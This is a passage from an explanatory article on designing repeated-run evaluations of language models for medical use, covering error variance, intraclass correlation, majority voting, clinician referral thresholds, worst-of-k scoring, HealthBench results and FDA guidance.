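With a fixed budget, a tester has to choose between asking more questions and repeating each one more often. For average accuracy, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of error. Some questions are harder than others, so the score depends on which questions the test happens to include. The model may also answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. For m questions with n runs each,

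variance of the average score = (V_questions + V_runs/n)/m.

V_questions is the variance in the chance of a correct answer across questions, and V_runs is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs reduce only V_runs/n, while more questions reduce the whole expression.

In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes V_questions 1/12 and V_runs 1/6. A budget of 1,000 runs would then give these margins of error:

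| Questions | Runs of each | 95% margin for average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 6.2 points |
| 20 | 50 | 12.9 points |

If the tester can't get more questions, repeating each question still helps, but each extra run helps less than the one before. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. Unlimited runs could not reduce it by more than two-thirds.

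The limit can be much lower in practice. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems at a temperature of 0.3, five times for each of two prompts. On average, a model either solved all five runs or failed all five for 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Repetition would probably help more at a higher temperature, or with questions like the symptom descriptions that Kopka and colleagues used, many of which o4-mini-high got right on only some runs.

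New questions also cost money, particularly when physicians have to write them and agree on the answers. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precise average for a given budget:

n = √[(V_runs/V_questions) × (cost of a question/cost of a run)].

In their data, V_runs/V_questions was about 0.28. If a new question costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per question is √28 ≈ 5. With the variance ratio of 2 from Miller's example, it is √200 ≈ 14. The cost of a run should include grading. If a physician grades every answer by hand, a new question may cost only ten times as much as a run, and the best number for a variance ratio of 0.28 falls to about two.

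Repetition is more valuable when a tester compares two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels much of the variation in difficulty, but not the randomness of the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 164 programming problems and a model that solves about half of them. If the tester runs each problem once and compares only the overall scores, a difference must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from random answers. Averaging four runs halves the error from random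 answers, so at least four runs per question would be needed to make the two errors equal.

For average consistency, the best division is different again. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, considers yes/no questions and estimates how often a run differs from the model's most probable answer. With m questions and n runs of each, the expected squared error is at most

1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn).

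The second term comes from the bias in the agreement rate, which more questions can't reduce. For a total of B runs, the limit is lowest with m = √(πB/8) questions and n = √(8B/π) runs per question, so both are proportional to the square root of the total. With 1,000 runs, this gives about 20 questions with 50 runs each, which was the least accurate division in the table.

Nowak's result is cautious because it assumes the largest possible bias, which occurs when a model's answers split evenly on every question. A model that nearly always gives the same answer would need fewer runs. Testers can also avoid this bias by measuring pairwise agreement, which is correct on average even with two runs per question, and then use most of the budget to test more questions.

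It may be better to use some of the runs to test different wordings of the question. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compares how models rate humans and AI systems. The researchers calculated the rating differences separately for odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats, and the two sets correlated at 0.98. Results from different wordings of the prompt correlated at only 0.53 on average, and results in English and Chinese at 0.56. More runs of the same wording would have made the results look more precise without showing how much they depended on that wording.

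### Why 250 runs are not 250 cases

Runs of the same question resemble one another, so they carry less information about a model's general behaviour than the same number of different questions. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation that lies between questions. For estimating an average over questions of the same kind, n runs of one question are worth

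n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent observations. If ρ is 0, every run counts in full. If ρ is 1, any number of runs counts as one.

Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Establishing best practices in large language model research* that ignoring this can reverse a conclusion. They reanalysed the study of bias in peer review that ran 250 repetitions. Its researchers had asked GPT-3.5 whether to accept 30 medical abstracts, each attributed in turn to 30 universities in three tiers of prestige. This gave 900 combinations and 225,000 answers. GPT-3.5 accepted 38.4% of abstracts when they were attributed to top-tier universities, 37.5% for the middle tier and 36.7% for the low tier.

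An analysis that treated all 225,000 answers as independent found small but highly significant differences. Gallo and colleagues repeated it with a model that allowed for similarities between answers about the same abstract or university. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference from the middle tier:

| Comparison with the middle tier | Odds ratio, treating runs as independent | Odds ratio, allowing for similarity |
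|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 1.04 (1.02–1.06), P < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95–1.22), P = 0.27 |
| Low tier | 0.97 (0.95–0.99), P = 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83–1.07), P = 0.36 |

The estimated differences hardly changed, but the confidence intervals became about six times as wide and neither difference was still significant. The intraclass correlation was 0.69, so the 250 runs of each combination were equivalent to only 1.45 independent observations. The simple analysis had therefore overstated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. More runs would not have helped, because with a correlation of 0.69 even an infinite number is equivalent to only 1/0.69 ≈ 1.45 independent observations.

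The corrected analysis doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 was unbiased. Gallo and colleagues calculated that a study of this size would have only a 33% chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points. A power calculation that allowed for the correlation would have led the original researchers to include more abstracts.

Those researchers had argued that a model's random answers might count as independent samples. They do when the abstract and university are fixed, because each run is then a separate draw. The 250 runs therefore show very precisely how GPT-3.5 treats that combination, but they show almost nothing about how it would treat a different abstract. A claim about bias in general depends on the number of abstracts and universities tested. For a hospital that cares only about its own 40 standard questions, however, every run of those questions provides useful data.

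Zhou and colleagues measured how much pooling all runs distorts confidence intervals. The pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for estimating performance on the 99 problems themselves. To avoid this, Miller recommends averaging the runs of each question first and then treating each question as one observation.

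High correlations are common. They ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 in the programming tests, and from 0.53 to 0.96 across the models that rated humans and AI systems. Even at 0.53, five runs are equivalent to only 1.6 independent observations.

A model can have a high intraclass correlation and still change its answers between runs. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored clinical summaries five times each. The intraclass correlation was at least 0.88 for every model, while Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. Small differences between scores lower the intraclass correlation only slightly, while kappa counts only exact matches. The correlation also rises when the items differ more from one another, even if the runs vary just as much.

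### A test with 5, 10, 15 and 20 runs

The number of runs a warning score needs depends on how the model's errors vary, so probability alone can't determine it. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (June 2026), Han, Shin and colleagues tested this on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society's teaching website. Each case had up to five images, a brief description of the patient and five possible answers. Four models answered each case 20 times at a temperature of 1, and also gave a confidence rating from 0% to 100%. On the median case, 59% of the website's users, mainly radiologists and trainees, had answered correctly.

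The researchers first compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of the most common answer from 5, 10, 15 and 20 runs:

| Model | First run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 15 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 74.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 52.1% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 46.8% | 45.7% | 46.8% | 46.8% |

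Only Claude improved significantly, from 46 correct cases to 52. Part of that gain may be chance, since its first run may have been worse than its average run. Only GPT-4o got more cases right with 20 runs than with 10, and it gained one. Gemini's accuracy fell slightly, and the researchers suggest its errors tended to repeat, which would leave little for more runs to correct.

They then measured how well several scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROCs. The last column is for a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs that gave an answer by the model's average stated confidence in it:

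| Model | Agreement rate, 20 runs | Entropy, 20 runs | Stated confidence, first run | Combined score, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The 20 runs were clearly worthwhile for Gemini, because its stated confidence was hardly better than chance. Claude's confidence from a single run did at least as well as agreement among 20 runs. A hospital should therefore test single-run confidence on its own model before paying for repeated runs.

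The combined score was the only one to reach significance for all four models. But Han and colleagues devised it after seeing these cases, so it may perform worse on other cases. With only 94 cases, the AUROCs are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Gemini's combined score runs from 0.73 to 0.92.

Han and colleagues conclude that about ten runs were enough to stabilise the scores. Fleiss' kappa was already stable at five, since it averages over all 94 cases. The correlation between agreement and accuracy took longer to settle. For Gemini, it was 0.35 with five runs, just over 0.5 with 15 and 0.50 with 20. The interval around the last figure is 0.33 to 0.64, which is too wide to show exactly where the benefit ends. Ten is a reasonable choice for multiple-choice questions like these. Farquhar and colleagues also used ten, while the early test on open-ended clinical questions used 15. Free-text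 answers may need more runs because they can vary in more ways.

The cost differed greatly between models. These are the averages for one case, with the time for each run added up:

| Model | Time, 1 run | Time, 10 runs | Time, 20 runs | Tokens, 10 runs | Tokens, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 seconds | 1.0 minute | 2.0 minutes | 43,000 | 87,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 seconds | 4.8 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 55,000 | 110,000 |
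| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 seconds | 9.1 minutes | 18.4 minutes | 89,000 | 178,000 |
| GPT-5 | 71 seconds | 15.8 minutes | 29.5 minutes | 64,000 | 128,000 |

A hospital can avoid the half-hour wait for GPT-5 by submitting all 20 runs at once. The doctor then waits only for the slowest run, although the hospital pays for the same number of tokens. But five of GPT-5's 1,880 runs took more than 500 seconds. At that rate, about one case in twenty would include such a run, so the system would need a rule for going ahead without it.

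### Stopping early

A tester can save runs through adaptive sampling, which means using the answers so far to decide whether to continue. In the simplest version, a tester who only wants to know whether a model's answers to a question vary stops at the first disagreement. In the anticoagulant case, that comes after about three runs on average. If the limit is 29 runs, only questions with very consistent answers will use all of them.

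The tester should set the stopping rule beforehand and should not estimate an agreement rate from runs that stop at the first disagreement. The last answer in such runs always differs from the earlier ones, so the rate will be misleading.

For a more precise score, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) developed a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*. It starts with a range of plausible answer distributions and narrows the range with each new answer. If a model keeps answering "yes" to a yes/no question, the ordinary formula gives an entropy of 0 after any number of runs, while the Bayesian estimate accounts for the number of answers. If the tester initially considers every probability of "yes" equally likely, the estimate starts at 0.72 bits and falls to 0.50 after five identical answers, 0.36 after ten and 0.24 after twenty.

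The calculation also shows how uncertain each estimate is. After ten identical answers, there is a 90% probability that the true entropy lies between 0.04 and 0.79 bits. After five "yes" and five "no" answers, the 90% range is 0.84 to 1 bit. In this simple version, a question with unanimous answers needs more runs than an evenly split one, which almost certainly has high entropy.

The full method reduces the uncertainty in two further ways. It learns from a set of training questions how many different meanings the answers to a question typically have, and it uses the probability the model assigned to each of its answers. If the first answer had a probability of 0.98, all other answers together can have at most 0.02, so the entropy must be close to 0. The method can therefore be useful after a single run. It keeps sampling until its uncertainty about the entropy falls to a level the tester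 has chosen.

Ciosek and colleagues tested the method with three open models on four sets of general questions and arithmetic problems. On average, it needed 59% as many runs as the method of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. With a fixed two runs per question, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.11 higher than that of ordinary discrete semantic entropy, but with five the difference was at most 0.03. None of the questions were medical. The full method needs the probabilities of whole answers, which many commercial services do not provide.

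### Runs for each purpose

These numbers are for one model with fixed settings and one wording of each question:

| Purpose | Runs per question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate average accuracy on questions of a given kind | 1, or 2–3 to measure variation as well | More questions reduce the error faster than more runs |
| Compare two models on the same questions | At least 4 | Differences in difficulty largely cancel out, but random variation between runs does not |
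| Estimate average pairwise agreement over many questions | 2–5 | The estimate is unbiased even with two runs |
| Estimate the average agreement rate over many questions | Up to about the square root of the total budget | With few runs, the rate is too high |
| Give each answer a risk score | About 10 | The scores changed little after that in the ultrasound study |
| Find out whether the answers to one question vary | Up to 29, stopping at the first disagreement | 29 identical answers put the chance of a different one below 10%, with 95% confidence |
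| Find an answer that the model gives 10%, 5% or 1% of the time | 29, 59 or 299 | Each gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
| Estimate a share of about 60% to within 10 points | About 92 | The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs |

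## Voting, referral and reporting with repeated answers

Once a hospital has several answers to the same question, it can give the user the most common one, or pass the question to a clinician if the answers disagree. Researchers can also use these answers to report how bad a model's worst answers are, which you can't see from an average score.

### Majority voting

Majority voting replaces a single answer with the most common answer from several runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced a version called self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models write out their reasoning, sampled 40 outputs per question, and took a vote on the final answers. On school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with voting. The researchers hypothesized that correct chains of reasoning tend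 to agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do.

Voting moves the output towards the modal answer, so it helps only where that answer is right. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly in 60% of runs. The chance that at least three of five runs are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If the model is right in only 40% of runs, the same calculation gives 0.32. More runs widen the gap:

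| Chance that one run is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 15% |

Voting can therefore raise a test score while making some answers worse. If a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each of 70 questions and a 40% chance on each of another 30, it will get 54 right on average with single runs and about 57 with votes of five runs. With unlimited runs per vote, it would get the 70 right but always get the other 30 wrong.

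Voting also makes answers more repeatable, whether or not they are right. In both rows of the table, two clinicians who each ask once will get the same answer 52% of the time, compared with 74% if each takes a vote of 25 runs.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can recover an answer that appears in only 30% of runs, provided the wrong answers are diverse. Given enough runs, that answer will win if seven wrong answers have a 10% chance each. It will lose to a single wrong answer with a 40% chance, which might occur when the training text is full of outdated advice. More runs do not always improve accuracy, although the guide states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of runs. In the ultrasound test by Han and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy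 fell slightly.

Voting is most useful against rare mistakes. A dangerous answer that a model gives in 10% of runs will be the majority answer in five runs less than 1% of the time.

Wang, Wei and colleagues note that their method needs a fixed set of possible answers. Treatment plans are harder to vote on because they have several parts. Suppose two runs recommend drug A at 5 mg, two recommend drug B at 20 mg, and one recommends drug A at 20 mg. Separate votes on the drug and the dose would select drug A at 20 mg, which only one run recommended and which could be an overdose. It is safer to vote on whole plans and to ask a clinician if the vote is tied, as it is here.

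### Referring questions to a clinician

A referral system sends a question to a clinician when agreement among the repeated answers falls below a set threshold. A higher threshold catches more errors but creates more work for clinicians.

Suppose a clinic's model answers 1,000 questions a month, with ten runs each, and the system returns the modal answer. Clinicians grade one month's answers and find that 100 are wrong. They then work out what different thresholds would have done, assuming that each referral takes five minutes and that the clinician corrects every error:

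| Refer the question if | Questions referred | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Clinicians' time | Extra referrals per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 runs or fewer agree | 120 | 40 | 60 | 10 hours | 3 |
| 8 runs or fewer agree | 205 | 55 | 45 | 17 hours | 6 |
| 9 runs or fewer agree | 340 | 70 | 30 | 28 hours | 9 |
| Always | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 83 hours | 22 |

Referring 120 questions at random would catch only about 12 errors, so disagreement between runs is useful for choosing which questions to refer. But each further expansion of referral catches fewer errors per question referred, because the remaining errors are in questions on which the runs mostly agree. The last 30 errors are among the 660 questions with unanimous answers, and no agreement threshold can separate them from the 630 correct ones.

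The best threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Nine referrals to a clinician may be worthwhile to correct one wrong anticoagulant dose, but not to correct one wrong clinic opening time. A clinic can set different thresholds for different kinds of questions, and send possible emergencies to a person whatever the agreement rate. It should also check the chosen threshold on new questions, since a threshold that looks best on one month's answers may do so partly by chance. It should check again after changing the model or the number of runs.

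Clinicians who receive a referred question should decide on their own answer before they see the model's, so that they don't anchor on it. Normand and colleagues suspected this kind of anchoring in their expert.

### Why agreement should not be shown as proof

Users may read a label such as "10 of 10 runs agree" as a 100% chance that the answer is right. In the clinic's case, about one in 22 unanimous answers was wrong, and with a weaker model more than half could be wrong.

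*Notes2Skills* (2026), a paper on AI systems that learn from laboratory notebooks, gives a non-medical example. Three versions of a system each processed 22 files five times, and each version always chose the same action for the same file. Their kappa values, which measure agreement with the correct actions after correcting for chance, were 0.09, 0.00 and 1.00. A label showing agreement between runs would have been the same for the version that was right on every file and the two that did little or no better than chance.

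If a clinic wants to show users a number, it should be the measured error rate for similar answers, such as "in our tests, 1 in 22 answers like this was wrong". When the runs disagree, a clinician learns more from seeing the competing answers than from a percentage, because the answers show what the disagreement is about.

### Asking again or consulting another model

In an article for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, the researchers who studied four hospital decisions advise clinicians that "at a minimum" it is worth re-prompting or consulting more than one model. This is a sensible way to find disagreement, but it can't confirm that an answer is correct.

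In the anticoagulant case, a second run would differ from the first 54% of the time, showing the clinician that the model's advice is inconsistent. But if a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two runs will differ only 18% of the time. Two matching answers are therefore weak evidence that the model is consistent, and even weaker evidence that it is right.

Asking again can also do harm if the clinician stops once the model gives the answer they wanted. Suppose a doctor hopes to restart the anticoagulant before discharge, and the model recommends this in 30% of runs. The doctor has a 66% chance of seeing that advice at least once in three attempts. To avoid this, clinicians can decide beforehand how many times to ask, use a new session each time, and read all the answers.

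Asking a second model can reveal problems that repeating the question to the first would miss. Asking OpenEvidence again about the anticoagulant would probably not have exposed its failure to mention the risk of stroke, while asking any of the other models would have. However, a disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is right, so the clinician then has to consult a guideline or a colleague. The Pennsylvania researchers recommend using a model to "broaden consideration, not narrow it", which works best when the clinician compares the reasons in the answers rather than just counting votes.

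### The chance that every answer is acceptable

If a model gives an acceptable answer with probability p, the chance that k independent answers are all acceptable is pᵏ. If p = 0.9 and five patients each ask the same question once, the chance that all five get an acceptable answer is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one does not. To have a 90% chance that all five answers are acceptable, the model must give acceptable answers about 98% of the time.

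This formula applies to one question at a time. The average accuracy on a whole test isn't enough to calculate the share of questions with k right answers, because the errors may be spread evenly or concentrated in a few questions. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning about health records, therefore reports four numbers: average accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right on every run, the share it gets right at least once, and the share on which all runs agree. For three invented models that answer yes/no questions five times each, these would be:

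| Model | Average accuracy | Right on all five runs | Right at least once | All five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every question | 90% | 59% | Nearly 100% | 59% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Always right on 59% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 59% | 59% | 59% | 100% |

The first two models have the same average, but repeating the questions can expose errors only in the first. The first and third models are both right on all five runs for 59% of questions. On the other questions, the first model's answers vary, while the third repeats its mistakes.

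*CliniCARE-Bench* calculates these reliability scores only from cases in which every run produced a gradable verdict. This keeps the definitions simple, but could make a model that sometimes fails to answer look more reliable than it is. Researchers who follow this rule should report how many cases they excluded.

### Worst-of-k scoring

When graders give each answer a score rather than just a pass or fail, researchers can report the lowest score among k answers, a method called worst-of-k or worst-at-k scoring. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026), researchers ran a model ten times on each of 74 dental cases and scored every answer. For each k from 1 to 10, they drew k of the ten scores at random, took the lowest, and averaged the result over all the cases.

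Suppose nine answers to one question score 0.8 and the tenth scores 0.2. The average is 0.74, which is also the expected worst-of-1 score. A random set of five has a 50% chance of including the low-scoring answer, so the expected worst-of-5 score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50. The worst-of-10 score is 0.20. Worst-of-k scores are not comparable across different values of k, because a larger k can only lower the expected score or leave it unchanged.

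In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied worst-of-k scoring, which takes the lowest score among k answers, to 60 clinical cases with ten answers each. At k = 10, scores fell by about a third for MedGPT, a specialised medical model, and by about two-thirds for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, so an independent test would be useful.

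Worst-of-k scoring also selects for the grader's harshest mistakes. If an automated grader wrongly fails 2% of good answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 28% chance of failing at least one of 16 good answers. Clinicians should therefore check a sample of the lowest-scoring answers before anyone attributes the low scores to the model.

### HealthBench

OpenAI used worst-of-k in HealthBench, a test it released in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic health conversations. GPT-4.1 graded each model's reply against criteria written by doctors. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 0.60, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

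TechRound reports that when HealthBench put the same question to a model 16 times, the worst score could be a third lower than the average. For a model with o3's average of 0.60, the worst score would be 0.40. A typical user would not get an answer that bad, since each user sees only one answer, but one of 16 people asking the same question could.

OpenAI's newer results emphasise averages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, gives scores on HealthBench Professional, a related test:

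| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI ran the test on its competitors' models itself and adjusted the scores for answer length. It reports each model's best result across reasoning-effort settings, but no worst-of-k score. These percentages can't be compared with o3's 0.60 because they come from a different test, and they don't show whether the gap between average and worst answers has narrowed since 2025.

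This gap matters because so many people ask health questions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) states that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If each asked one question and 1% of the answers were unacceptable, 2.3 million people would get an unacceptable answer every week. The same announcement reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. This figure doesn't show whether the remaining problems are spread across many questions or repeat on a few.

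### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what companies should submit when applying to sell a device that uses AI. As Shyr and colleagues explain, the draft recommends measuring both repeatability and reproducibility, and defines them nearly as NIST does.

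The guidance is not binding. In July 2026 the FDA's website still marked it as a draft and "not for implementation". The FDA had put the final version on its B-list for the fiscal year ending in September 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* describes the B-list as documents the agency intends to publish "as resources permit", after its A-list priorities.

In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance, and invited comments until 19 October. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper discusses variable outputs and confabulation. The FDA paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could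 do. After a device goes on sale, the company might retest it periodically against preset thresholds or have clinicians review a sample of real answers. Repeated runs would help with the periodic tests, because a difference between single answers from two tests could come from chance or from a change in the model.

The standard a device would have to meet is still undecided. Digital Health Insights asks whether a device must be right the first time, every time, or could get some of the leeway doctors have. One possibility is to compare its answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians. That would work for questions with an accepted answer, but not for cases like the anticoagulant decision, where good doctors may not agree.

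These proposals have little direct effect on the chatbots people use now. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". The Pennsylvania researchers argue that general models used for clinical advice probably meet the legal definition of a medical device, though the FDA does not oversee them. In the UK, a workshop report from the MHRA, the medical device regulator, notes that models can give different answers to the same prompt and recommends that official guidance address hallucinations.

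### What a study should report

The CHART reporting guideline covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, and TRIPOD-LLM covers biomedical studies of language models more broadly. Both call for details of the model and the prompts, which other researchers need to repeat a test. *The Evaluation of Generative AI Should Include Repetition to Assess Stability* adds that researchers should explain how they repeated their tests, and cites an earlier checklist called STAGER.

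For a study based on repeated runs, readers need at least the following:

1. The exact prompts, model version, access route, settings and dates.
2. The number of questions, wordings and runs of each, with the reason for choosing that number of runs.
3. The rule for deciding whether two answers match, and how often the judge applied it wrongly.
4. The number of refusals, unfinished answers and excluded cases, and how the researchers counted them.
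5. Average accuracy, pairwise agreement, and the share of questions with acceptable answers on all k runs, with k stated.
6. The share of unanimous answers that were wrong.
7. For voting, the accuracy of single runs as well, and the number of questions on which voting made the answer better or worse.
8. For referral, the threshold, the share of questions referred, and the errors missed, measured on questions that the researchers did not use to choose the threshold.
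9. Every answer in full, unless patient privacy prevents it.
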